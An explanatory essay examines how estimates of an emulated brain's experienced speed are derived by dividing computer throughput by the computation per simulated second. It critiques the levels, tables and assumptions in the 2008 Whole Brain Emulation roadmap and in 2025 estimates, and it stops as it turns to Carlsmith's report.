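# From FLOPs to experienced time: the assumptions behind estimates of how fast an emulated brain would live

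## How computing speed is turned into experienced time

A whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Writers often call making one "uploading". If such a model ever ran and had a mind, that mind need not experience time at the pace of a biological one, because a faster computer would run the model through its states sooner. To estimate the difference, several authors divide a computer's speed by the amount of arithmetic they think one second of brain activity requires. They take the result as the number of seconds the emulated person lives for each second on an ordinary clock. Such figures underlie predictions about economies of emulated workers, how many people a given stock of computers could support, and how much happiness or suffering those people would have.

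### Emulation and simulation

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) describes how a brain might be uploaded. Technicians would vitrify the brain (cool it into a glass-like solid), cut it into thin slices and scan the slices under microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the cells and their connections to produce a three-dimensional map. Programmers would then combine the map with a library of neuroscientific theory on how each type of component computes, and run the result on a powerful computer. The program could inhabit a virtual world or control a robot body.

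Nobody has emulated a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the field, called the technology "currently only a theoretical technology". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still found meaningful progress only in small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level functions of another program or machine. In their usage, a simulation copies the outward results of a system, while an emulation copies the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description. Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style well, but if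 asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Zanichelli and colleagues also require a "whole brain" model to include at least 90 per cent of the neurons in the biological original.

The words "at some suitable level" matter a great deal for speed. A modeller has to choose an emulation level, which is the finest detail the model represents. The options range from the averaged activity of large groups of neurons down to the positions of single molecules. Simulating the same stretch of brain activity in finer detail takes more arithmetic.

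### Neurons, spikes and operations

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells, and a human brain has about 86 billion of them. A neuron adds up the electrical inputs it receives, and when the total passes a threshold it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its output fibre. The spike then reaches synapses, the contact points where one neuron acts on another, mostly chemically. The physiologist Edgar Adrian showed in 1928 that nerve signals consist of such discrete pulses and that a stronger stimulus makes them more frequent.

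The term "neural event" covers both a spike and its arrival at a synapse, so anyone counting neural events has to specify which they include. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a widely used model of the tissue beneath one square millimetre of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The model has on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In ten seconds of modelled activity it produces about 2.47 million spikes, which lead to about 9.6 billion arrivals at synapses, nearly 4,000 per spike.

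A computer commonly runs such a model in time steps. At each step it calculates the new state of every neuron from the previous state and the inputs, finds which neurons have crossed the threshold, and passes their spikes on to the neurons they contact. In the cortex model a step covers at most 0.1 milliseconds, so one second of activity takes at least 10,000 steps. Simulated time, which neuroscientists also call model time or biological time, is how much time has passed in the modelled brain. Wall-clock time is how much time has passed in the real world while the computer runs the model. The two can differ greatly. In the early 1950s, as Sandberg and Bostrom recall, calculating a single spike from the equations of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley took eight hours of labour on a hand-cranked calculator, and the spike covered only a few thousandths of a second of simulated time.

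Computing work is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition, multiplication or similar step on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, which many authors write as FLOPS, is the number of FLOPs a machine performs per second. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on simulating brains with supercomputers, cites a model of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A machine that sustained 10^21 FLOP/s would be about 137,000 times as fast.

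### The division

Let H be the hardware throughput, the number of operations that a computer performs per second. Let C be the cost per simulated second, the number of operations that it takes to advance the brain model by one second of simulated time. Then

speedup = H / C

H is measured in operations per wall-clock second and C in operations per simulated second, so H/C gives the speedup in simulated seconds per wall-clock second. A speedup of 1 is the pace of a living brain.

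C is the product of several factors. For a model whose finest detail is the spike and the changing state of each synapse, Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^15 synapses, 10 operations per synapse per step and 1,000 steps per second. These multiply to 10^19 operations per second, but they print a total of 10^18. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the product would be 10^20. They estimate 10^15 for a coarser model, of groups of neurons and their average activity, and 10^22 for a finer one, which follows electrical currents across the membranes of small segments of each cell. They offer these estimates only as orders of magnitude and call them "quite debatable".

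Suppose now that somebody owns a computer of 10^21 FLOP/s and wants to run one emulated person on it.

| Cost per simulated second (C) | Speedup | Simulated time in one wall-clock day | Wall-clock time for an 80-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 1,000,000 | about 2,700 years | about 42 minutes |
| 10^18 FLOP | 1,000 | about 2.7 years | about 29 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.1 | 2.4 hours | 800 years |

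The machine is the same in every row, so the ten-million-fold spread in speed comes entirely from C. Because the speedup is inversely proportional to C, an estimate of C that is ten times too low makes the estimated speedup ten times too high.

These computing requirements cover only the brain. An emulated person also needs a body and surroundings, and virtual surroundings have to speed up along with the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s at normal pace, which they call a minuscule fraction of what the brain needs. That is fair if C is 10^18 or more. If C is 10^15, the environment would add a substantial fraction of the computation the brain needs, and the millionfold speedup in the first row would shrink accordingly.

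The same division can be reversed to estimate what a given speed costs. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* sets out the reasoning of the economist Robin Hanson, who calls an emulated human mind that lives and works in a computer an "em". If an em called Anna runs twice as fast as one called Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, which costs about twice as much, but only about as much memory as he does. An em or its employer can therefore buy speed. If C is 10^18, the 10^21 FLOP/s machine could run either one mind at a thousand times the normal pace or a thousand minds at the normal pace, and the total simulated time would be the same.

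### Speedup, real-time factor and experienced time

Neuroscientists who time their simulations usually publish the inverse of the speedup. Senk and colleagues define this real-time factor as wall-clock time divided by model time, so a value above 1 means the simulation runs slower than a living brain. One simulation that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, of 16 large neurons from the cerebellum and 244,000 small cells that send them input, took 2.5 hours on a 128-processor computer to simulate two seconds of activity. That is a real-time factor of 4,500, or a speedup of 1/4,500. For the 10^21 FLOP/s machine, the three real-time factors would be 0.000001, 0.001 and 10.

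The word "speedup" can also mislead. Senk and colleagues warn that in computing it ordinarily means the wall-clock time a program takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on many. If a brain model needs 1,000 minutes per simulated second on one processor and 10 minutes on a hundred, a computer scientist would call that a speedup of 100. But the model on a hundred processors still runs 600 times slower than a biological brain, so its speedup in the sense of H / C is 1/600.

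Experienced time, which many authors call subjective time, is how long a stretch of life lasts for the one who lives it. It is distinct from both simulated time and wall-clock time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky introduce it with an upload that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the physical world through a camera. One second of objective time corresponds to 17 minutes of subjective time, so while a dropped coffee mug falls, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. They calculate that at a speedup of a million, a subjective year would take 31 seconds of objective time.

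They distinguish this from a person's impression of how much time has passed. Someone may believe it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two, and a stimulant may make an hour seem longer than it was. In such cases, they argue, the person misjudges time while the brain's basic computations run at about the same rate. The drug more likely makes the brain move faster from thought to thought and spend less subjective time on each. In the upload, the computations themselves run faster, so the whole mental life, including any misjudgements of time, goes by more quickly as seen from outside.

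H and C, however, measure only operations, and their ratio compares simulated time with wall-clock time. Treating 17 simulated minutes as 17 minutes of someone's experience requires a further assumption. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state part of this assumption at the start of the example: "Suppose that an upload could be sentient."

### Five premises

To get from a computer's rated speed to a quantity of life and welfare, an author has to grant five things.

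- Sufficient level: at some level of detail, a computer model reproduces the mind that goes with the brain it models.
- Known cost: advancing the model at that level by one simulated second takes a known number of operations.
- Usable throughput: every operation per second in the machine's rating can go towards running one mind faster.
- Felt equivalence: the emulated mind experiences a simulated second as a second, whatever the wall clock shows.
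- Aggregation: lives and welfare add up by experienced time, so that a thousand experienced years count for a thousand times as much as one, however briefly the computer ran.

How many operations a brain model needs and how much of a computer's speed it can use are engineering questions. Once a modeller has chosen a level of detail, anyone can count the model's operations and time the program on a real machine. The operation count alone, however, doesn't determine how fast the model will run. A thousand computers can run a thousand separate brain models side by side, but whether they can run one model a thousand times faster also depends on how quickly its parts can exchange spikes.

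The claim that some level of detail is sufficient for emulating a brain is partly about engineering and partly philosophical. Sandberg and Bostrom state the engineering part as an assumption of "scale separation": somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a scale below which the details don't affect how the larger system functions, much as a programmer can treat a computer as a device that handles bits and ignore the electric currents underneath. Experiments can help test this assumption, because a model that leaves out something essential should sooner or later behave differently from the brain. The philosophical part concerns "mind emulation", which Sandberg and Bostrom place near the top of their ranking of possible successes. In a mind emulation, the model has the same kind of subjective mental states as the original brain would have had. This requires multiple realizability,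 the thesis that different physical systems can have the same mental state. Their report, the source of the best-known estimates of the computing power required, takes no position on whether an emulated brain would be conscious, and Zanichelli and colleagues also set the question aside.

Felt equivalence and aggregation are both philosophical assumptions, but the first is about how physical processes relate to conscious experience and the second is about value. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the moral question with an upload that commits a crime and is sentenced to four years. Four objective years might be millennia for the prisoner, while four subjective years might be over in a couple of days. They propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, under which subjective duration is what counts whenever the duration of an experience matters in its own right, but they say they do not argue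 for it. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen rejects the idea that felt duration in itself changes how much a pleasure or pain contributes to a person's welfare. A reader who agrees with him could accept that the upload lives through 17 minutes while the mug falls, and still deny that its pleasure over those minutes is worth more than a second's pleasure.

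## How detailed the emulation must be, and what one simulated second costs

The premises of sufficient level and known cost both rely on the outcome of one meeting. On 26 and 27 May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, brought together specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to discuss what emulating a brain would take. Sandberg and Bostrom drew on the discussion in their 2008 roadmap, which adapted a scale of levels proposed by one participant, John Fiala.

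The scale has eleven levels, from least to most detailed. Level 1 processes information as classic AI programs do, and level 2 connects whole brain regions. Levels 3, 4 and 5 are the models whose costs were discussed earlier. Level 3 models groups of neurons, level 4 models individual spiking neurons, and level 5 models electrophysiology, which covers the voltage, currents and ion concentrations in each short segment, or compartment, of a neuron. Level 5 also includes ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the cell's membrane. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of the cell's chemistry. Levels 7 to 9 add proteins, the complexes they form, and the locations of those complexes in the cell. Level 10 tracks single molecules, and level 11 tracks the quantum interactions in and between them.

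Higher-numbered levels require more arithmetic but less scientific understanding. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, but nobody can write down what a whole brain region computes. A modeller who doesn't know which details matter can include them all, which takes more operations. For this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom think the first emulations may need finer detail than later ones, so the number of operations per simulated second could fall over time even for the same brain.

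### The poll and the criteria of success

At the workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom took an informal poll on how much detail an emulation needs. Most participants settled on levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but expected emulations to run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala argued that a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain. He thought it would probably need level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, signalling molecules inside the cell and the randomness of synapses contribute. Other participants put the minimum for an individual brain at level 5.

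The roadmap's acknowledgements name thirteen participants, including Robin Hanson, so the consensus is the judgement of a small group. It also leaves the required computation very uncertain, because the roadmap estimates that going from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the operations per simulated second by ten million.

How detailed an emulation must be also depends on what it is supposed to achieve, for which Sandberg and Bostrom use a second scale. Its lowest criteria concern data: an inventory of the brain's parts (1a), a complete scan (1b) and a database that combines them (2). An emulation meets criterion 3 if it produces activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep, and criterion 4 if it shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. It meets criterion 5 if its activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other and it keeps most of that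 brain's memories and skills. The three highest criteria are met by an emulation that can fill a social role, such as doing a normal human job (6a), a mind emulation, which has the subjective states of the original (6b), and an emulation that counts as a continuation of the original person (6c).

The roadmap sets these three aside ("we will not examine criteria 6abc"), adding that it isn't obvious how the criteria relate to one another, or how far meeting 4 and 5 would also meet the others. This limits how its operation counts can be used. A model of an economy of emulated workers needs 6a, and a sum of experienced years needs 6b, but the roadmap's levels of detail and computing estimates are aimed at criteria 1 to 5. The gap is smaller for the economic model. In the roadmap's list of assumptions, everything up to and including 6a seems to need no strong metaphysical claim, and an emulation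 that kept a person's skills and behaved as that person does could presumably do the person's job. No similar argument leads from behaviour to 6b without assuming multiple realizability. Whether an emulation with more operations per second would have more experience, or a different kind, is a further question about felt equivalence.

Sandberg and Bostrom name one level of detail that would plausibly be enough for nearly everything, a simulation of every particle in the brain. If mental facts depend entirely on physical facts, such a simulation should also reproduce the mind, whatever the right theory of mind is. They consider this much detail excessive because brain function and psychology seem to depend on structures larger than atoms. A less detailed emulation therefore works only if some coarser level leaves out nothing important.

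### Does the brain have a cut-off?

That is the assumption of scale separation, which Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate with two physical systems. In a laser, many atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but a physicist can predict how the beam's modes grow and decay without following the atoms. In a turbulent fluid, the small eddies keep influencing the large ones, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small scales too. If the brain resembles the laser, a model at some level of detail is sufficient. If it resembles the turbulent fluid at every scale, they accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible, since a model at any one scale would leave out influences from smaller scales.

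They see several places where the cut might fall. An emulation might use a simple rule for how a synapse transmits signals and changes strength instead of simulating the detailed chemistry inside it. It might also track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that an emulation could model the activity of minicolumns, small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex, instead of individual neurons.

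The evidence Sandberg and Bostrom cite is mixed on how much detail an emulation needs. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances can grow into differences of behaviour. This is evidence against models that average over groups of neurons, but weaker evidence against level 4, which already includes every neuron and every spike. Work on "dendritic computing" bears more directly on level 4. A neuron's dendrites, the branching fibres that receive its inputs, can combine signals nonlinearly, so that parts of one cell act like a small network. A model that treats the neuron as a single point leaves this out. But according to a 2006 review that Sandberg and Bostrom also cite, single-neuron models with only a few compartments can achieve most of the task-specific computation known to matter biologically. The role of chemistry is also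 unresolved. Neuroscientists have identified about 200 chemical species involved in changing the strength of synapses, but much of that complexity may consist of parallel ways of doing a few core jobs.

The roadmap proposes a test. Researchers would build a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, simplify it step by step and note when its behaviour begins to deviate. Nobody has such a standard for a mammalian brain. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that a central question, which biological details a faithful emulation needs, was still unresolved. They would look for the answer in roundworms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, where a laboratory can hope to record the wiring, activity and molecular make-up of the same individual.

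### Koene's objection

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop and proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, thinks the roadmap is not a roadmap at all. He told Muehlhauser, in an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, that it contained no concrete plan by which emulation is both possible and feasible. He said it dealt almost entirely with acquiring data on the brain's structure and didn't explicitly address system identification, which he called fundamental to questions about "levels of detail".

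System identification means working out what an unknown device does from its inputs and outputs. To apply it to the brain, an engineer chooses a piece of tissue, decides which incoming and outgoing signals matter, records both while the tissue is working, and fits a function that predicts the outputs from the inputs. Koene's example is Ted Berger's work on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a brain structure that is important for memory. Berger's device works with the timing and patterns of spikes, and Koene infers that this level of detail may often be adequate. But that conclusion depends on the choice of signals and a successful fit. Nobody can say which details an emulation can leave out before deciding which signals it must preserve.

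Sandberg and Bostrom recognise this problem. They call estimating a model's parameters from images the hardest and least understood issue in interpreting a scan, and they admit that it may decide whether the research programme is viable. They differ from Koene mainly about where the missing information will come from. The roadmap relies on scans plus a library of known cell types, while Koene expects that researchers will also need large amounts of electrical recording from living brains. If he is right, an operation count at a given level of detail estimates the computation needed to run a model that nobody has yet specified.

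Koene also has what he calls "strictly a hunch" that an emulation will use a mixture of levels, coarse in most places and finer where local dynamics require it. He answers "Yes-ish" to the roadmap's assumption of scale separation. With a mixture, the total computation would depend heavily on the finest parts. The roadmap estimates that a whole brain takes 10^22 operations per simulated second at level 5 and 10^25 at level 6. If one per cent of the brain needed level 6 and the rest ran at level 5, that one per cent would take 10^23 operations per simulated second, ten times as much as the rest. Even a tenth of one per cent at level 6 would double the total.

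### The processing table

For each level from 3 to 10, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the number of entities in the model, the operations for each entity and the number of time steps per second. The total, C, is the number of operations needed per simulated second. The table below shows five of the eight rows, along with the product of each row's factors.

| Level | Entities | FLOP per entity | Steps per second | Printed total | Product of the factors |
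|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, neuron populations | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 4, spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 10^19 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments with 10 state variables each | 10^3 per millisecond per compartment | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^21 |
| 6, metabolome | 10^16 compartments with 100 metabolites each | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
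| 10, single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^43 |

At level 10, each time step covers 10^-15 seconds because molecules move that fast. On the earlier example's 10^21 FLOP/s computer, one simulated second would take about 300 trillion years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that existing simulations of this kind, called molecular dynamics, typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds and reach a few microseconds on the best hardware. They expect such simulations to supply parameters for coarser brain models, but never to emulate a brain.

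The level 5 row doesn't multiply out, and the reason is a matter of units. A state variable is a quantity that the model has to remember and update, such as a voltage. The cost in this row is per compartment, so it already covers all ten of the compartment's state variables. It is also per millisecond, so it already covers however many steps the program takes within the millisecond. The calculation is then

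10^15 compartments × 10^3 FLOP per millisecond × 10^3 milliseconds = 10^21 FLOP per simulated second.

You can get the printed 10^22 by treating 10^3 FLOP as the computation for a single step and multiplying by 10^4 steps. Multiplying the per-millisecond figure by 10^16 state variables also gives 10^22, but counts each compartment's computation ten times. The per-step reading is the more likely mistake, since the rows from level 6 onwards all use 10^3 that way. But the per-millisecond unit fits the apparent source of the 10^3 figure, a 2004 count by the mathematical neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who put the Hodgkin–Huxley equations at 1,200 FLOP per millisecond of activity.

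An appendix to the roadmap gives a third value for the same kind of model. Sandberg and Bostrom take 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, all running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations at Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOP, and print a total of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This time they treat a figure per millisecond as a figure per second, so the total is a thousand times too low. On the machine of 10^21 FLOP/s, an emulated person at level 5 would live ten times slower than a biological one according to the main table, at almost exactly the normal pace according to the corrected row, and more than 800 times faster according to the appendix.

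The appendix row also allows 14 bytes of memory per compartment, or about 1.1 × 10^17 bits for the whole brain, but it mistakenly gives the total as 1.12 × 10^28 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the wrong figure in 2025 as the top of the roadmap's storage range.

The totals for levels 6 to 8 could be much too high because they assume that the program recalculates every concentration 10,000 times per second. Sandberg and Bostrom note elsewhere in the roadmap that gene expression changes over minutes to hours and doesn't need time steps as short as those for neurons, so a sensible program would update slow quantities rarely. The level 6 row also starts from ten times as many compartments as the level 5 row. With the same 10^15 compartments, its total would be 10^24.

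None of this mattered greatly for the roadmap's own purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom used the table to estimate when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run each level in real time. They calculated 2019 for level 4 and 2033 for level 5 if supercomputers kept improving as they had, and 2042 and 2068 on the slower trend of ordinary computers. (The faster trend proved too optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of a supercomputer in the class of 10^18 FLOP/s at $600 million.) If computing power grows exponentially, a tenfold error in C moves such a date by only about five years, so Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that exact numbers were unnecessary. But a speedup calculated from C is wrong by the same factor as C.

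### Time steps and spikes

Even with the level fixed, C depends on how the program advances the model. A time-driven program uses fixed time steps. An event-driven program keeps a queue of coming events, such as spikes that are due to arrive, and jumps straight to the earliest one. Sandberg and Bostrom give the cost of one simulated second for both, following a 2007 review of neural simulators by Romain Brette and colleagues:

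time-driven cost = c_U × N / dt + c_P × F × N × p

event-driven cost = (c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p

N is the number of neurons, dt the time step in seconds, F the number of spikes a neuron fires per second, and p the number of synapses per neuron. c_U is the computation needed for one update, c_P for passing a spike on to one synapse, and c_Q for putting an event into the queue and taking it out again. The roadmap doesn't define c_S, which is presumably the computation needed to work out when the receiving neuron will fire next.

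Sandberg and Bostrom, for example, use one spike per second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds. With these values, a time-driven program updates each neuron 10,000 times per simulated second and handles 10,000 spike arrivals per neuron. If an update takes 10 FLOP and an arrival takes 1 FLOP, each neuron needs 110,000 FLOP per simulated second. Halving the time step doubles the updates and nearly doubles the total, to 210,000 FLOP, although the simulated brain fires no more spikes. The increase is smaller if arrivals take more computation relative to updates, and would be 50 per cent if both took the same amount. Doubling the firing rate raises the original total by only 9 per cent, to 120,000 FLOP.

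The event-driven formula has no time step, and C is proportional to F, so the operations double if the neurons fire twice as often. Assuming that a typical human neuron fires three times per second rather than once therefore triples C. (In the cortex model that Senk and colleagues review, the average is about two and a half.) Brain activity also varies from moment to moment, so the speedup of an event-driven emulation on a fixed computer would fall whenever its neurons became busier, unless the owner kept some computing power in reserve.

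The two methods are about equally fast in the roadmap's example. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each delivering one spike per second, receives an input every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so jumping from one event to the next saves no time over taking fixed steps of that length. With fewer connections or lower firing rates, the event-driven program can skip longer gaps.

The biology being simulated determines how short the steps of a time-driven program must be. Some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on whether a spike arrives just before or just after the receiving neuron fires. From this and other evidence on spike timing, Sandberg and Bostrom infer that an emulation should conservatively resolve time more finely than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. Ion channels open within 0.1 milliseconds, which suggests steps of that length for models that represent them. Yet the level 4 row of their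 table uses steps of 1 millisecond. Steps of 0.4 milliseconds would require two and a half times as much computation.

### What one neuron costs

Izhikevich compared spiking-neuron models by how many features of real neurons' firing each could reproduce and by how many operations each needed per millisecond of simulated time. Sandberg and Bostrom reprint his results for eleven models, six of which are these:

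| Neuron model | Biological features | FLOP per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 3 | 5 |
| Izhikevich (2003) | 21 | 13 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 11 | 72 |
| Hindmarsh–Rose | 18 | 120 |
| Morris–Lecar | 14 | 600 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 19 | 1,200 |

The integrate-and-fire model only adds up a neuron's inputs and produces a spike when the total reaches a threshold. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations calculate the sodium, potassium and other currents that produce the spike. Izhikevich derived his model by reducing these equations to two variables while keeping the general shape of their behaviour. It has more features than the Hodgkin–Huxley model and needs about a ninetieth of the computation. Of the six models, only Morris–Lecar and Hodgkin–Huxley try to represent the physics of the cell, and the rest imitate its pattern of spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom say this shortcut is legitimate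 if the neuron's inner workings don't affect what the network receives, such as the exact timing of spikes. This is the assumption of scale separation applied to one cell.

Skocik and Long recounted the operations in 2014, which made the comparison between neuron models less clear. Combining their count with the earlier one, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage decays towards a resting value between inputs, needs 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, and that the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs a few hundred to well over a thousand. Izhikevich's model needs only 10 to 40 with coarse time steps. But its behaviour can change with the length of the step, and higher accuracy or smaller steps can raise the count to the hundreds or thousands, the same range as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations it was meant to replace. Zanichelli and colleagues add that studies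 disagree about which model is most efficient, depending on the accuracy they require and how they write the program.

Izhikevich's counts also cover only the current in the cell body, without dendrites or synapses. For 10^11 neurons, his least demanding model would need 5 × 10^14 FLOP per simulated second, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the most demanding, would need 1.2 × 10^17. The level 4 row gives 10^19 for synapses alone, assuming that every synapse takes ten operations at every step. On that assumption, the choice of neuron model hardly matters, because even the Hodgkin–Huxley model adds only about one per cent to the total.

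A program can instead update a synapse only when a spike arrives there. At one spike per second and the same ten operations, 10^15 synapses need 10^16 FLOP per simulated second, a thousandth of the earlier amount. Neurons would then account for more than nine-tenths of the computation if they were Hodgkin–Huxley models, and about a twentieth if they were the simplest models. Both programs simulate synapses at level 4, but on the 10^21 FLOP/s machine the earlier one gives a speedup of about 100 and this one up to 100,000. The method is valid only if the program can calculate, when a spike arrives, everything that happened to the synapse since the previous spike. That is straightforward for a response that simply fades, but harder for synapses with more complex chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues observe that researchers have published far less on the computation needed for synapse models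 than for neuron models, though synapses often account for most of the total.

At level 5 the number of compartments has a comparable effect. The usual guideline is to make compartments so short that the voltage barely differs from one to the next. This allows lengths of 100 to 200 micrometres in the unbranched parts of a neuron, but requires 10 micrometres or less where branches lie close together. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments and arrive at 10^4 per neuron. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, two to five may be enough in many situations to capture how the cell body and the dendrites interact. If 10^11 neurons run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations at 1,200 FLOP per millisecond per compartment, 10^4 compartments per neuron require 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP per simulated second and five require 6 × 10^17, both before synapses. These figures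 differ by a factor of 2,000 although both are for the electrophysiological level, so the name of the level does little to narrow down how many operations an emulation needs.

Other features of the brain could raise the total at any level. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how likely it was that an emulation would need each of several such features. They thought it very likely that it must include undiscovered neurotransmitters and ion channels, and the short-term adaptation of synapses, which adds one to three variables per synapse. They rated as "possible" a need to simulate the direct electrical influence of neurons on their neighbours, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which influence nearby neurons but change over seconds and so need fewer updates. Simulating the electric fields between cells would take about as much processing as a detailed compartment model of every neuron and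 glial cell. Koene told Muehlhauser that he agreed with all these ratings.

### The estimates of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements of brain emulation "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows what level of detail it needs. They cite the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which leaves out the 10^43 FLOP/s estimate for simulating single molecules. They work out two reference scenarios instead of choosing a level, counting operations as Skocik and Long did.

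Their "simplified lower-bound" scenario is meant to capture minimal spiking behaviour. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose response to each incoming spike rises and then fades. In their "illustrative moderately complex" scenario, each neuron has five compartments modelled with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which should probably be enough for some computation in the dendrites. The synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which each spike uses up part of a synapse's resources, which then recover over time.

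*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that presents the report, gives a single estimate for the human brain of about 10 exaFLOP/s (10^19 FLOP/s), with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The compute figure happens to equal the corrected level 4 figure in the roadmap. It is also ten thousand times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Joseph Carlsmith, estimating for a different purpose, thought was more likely than not enough for the brain's tasks.

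The 2025 report counts operations on 16-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. Published supercomputer ratings usually count operations on 64-bit numbers, so dividing one of those ratings by the report's 16-bit requirement would mix different units. For AI computers, Zanichelli and colleagues use 16-bit ratings. xAI's 100,000-chip Colossus cluster could in theory exceed 10^20 such operations per second. Dividing that rating by the report's requirement gives an emulation running at ten times normal speed. This assumes the program could use the cluster's full rated speed, which measurements of real simulations give little reason to expect.

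The 10^19 FLOP/s is more than 100 million FLOP/s for each of 86 billion neurons. A caption in the full report gives far lower figures for the mouse, 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron and about 0.1 petaFLOP/s in total. The website gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for the same animal, 50 to 100 times as much. At the caption's rates per neuron, a human brain would need only 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Synapses may explain the discrepancy. Five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, each using 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, need 6 million FLOP/s, close to the caption's upper value. If the neuron also has 10,000 synapses and each takes just one operation every 0.1 milliseconds, they add 100 million FLOP/s, close to the value implied by the website. The caption's figures would then leave out continuously updated synapses, which the website's would include.

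The same distinction explains an apparent conflict between the two roadmaps over event-driven programs. In Sandberg and Bostrom's example, the event-driven method was no faster than the time-driven one. Zanichelli and colleagues find that it can cut the requirements by several orders of magnitude, even when the Hodgkin–Huxley neurons still advance in fixed steps and only the synapses are event-driven. The difference is that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 time-driven formula already counted synapse updates only when spikes occurred, whereas the 2025 time-based estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues updates every synapse at every step. The reduction comes from dropping those updates, so the "lower-bound" scenario is a lower bound only for a program that keeps them. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the gain can shrink in large, densely connected networks with many spikes, because managing the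 event queue itself takes computation.

They stress that neither scenario is an upper bound. Detailed models may need hundreds of compartments per neuron, or representations whose computing requirements nobody has worked out. Both scenarios omit glia and neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that alters how whole groups of neurons respond. Both also omit long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synapses through which a brain learns, so an emulation built to either specification could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom had described a brain model whose synapses never changed as probably "a severely confused mind", with amnesia for anything new. It could not build up a career or a life story from one day to the next. The computation needed to add learning depends on the rule for changing synapses. The simplest rules store only each synapse's strength, while detailed ones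 track more than thirty substances. With 10^15 synapses and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each further operation per synapse per step adds another 10^19 FLOP to the simulated second.

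## Estimates of the brain's computing power, and what they were made for

Many published estimates of the brain's computing power were made for a different purpose from the roadmap's. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence want to know how powerful a computer must be to do what a human brain can do. A program could do this without working like a brain inside, just as a pocket calculator adds without working like one. These estimates are easy to confuse with the roadmap's because they use the same unit and often the same label, "the human brain".

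*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is one of the most detailed of these estimates. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when AI systems would be able to do the tasks that humans do. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating FLOP/s from facts about the brain.

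### What counts as matching a brain

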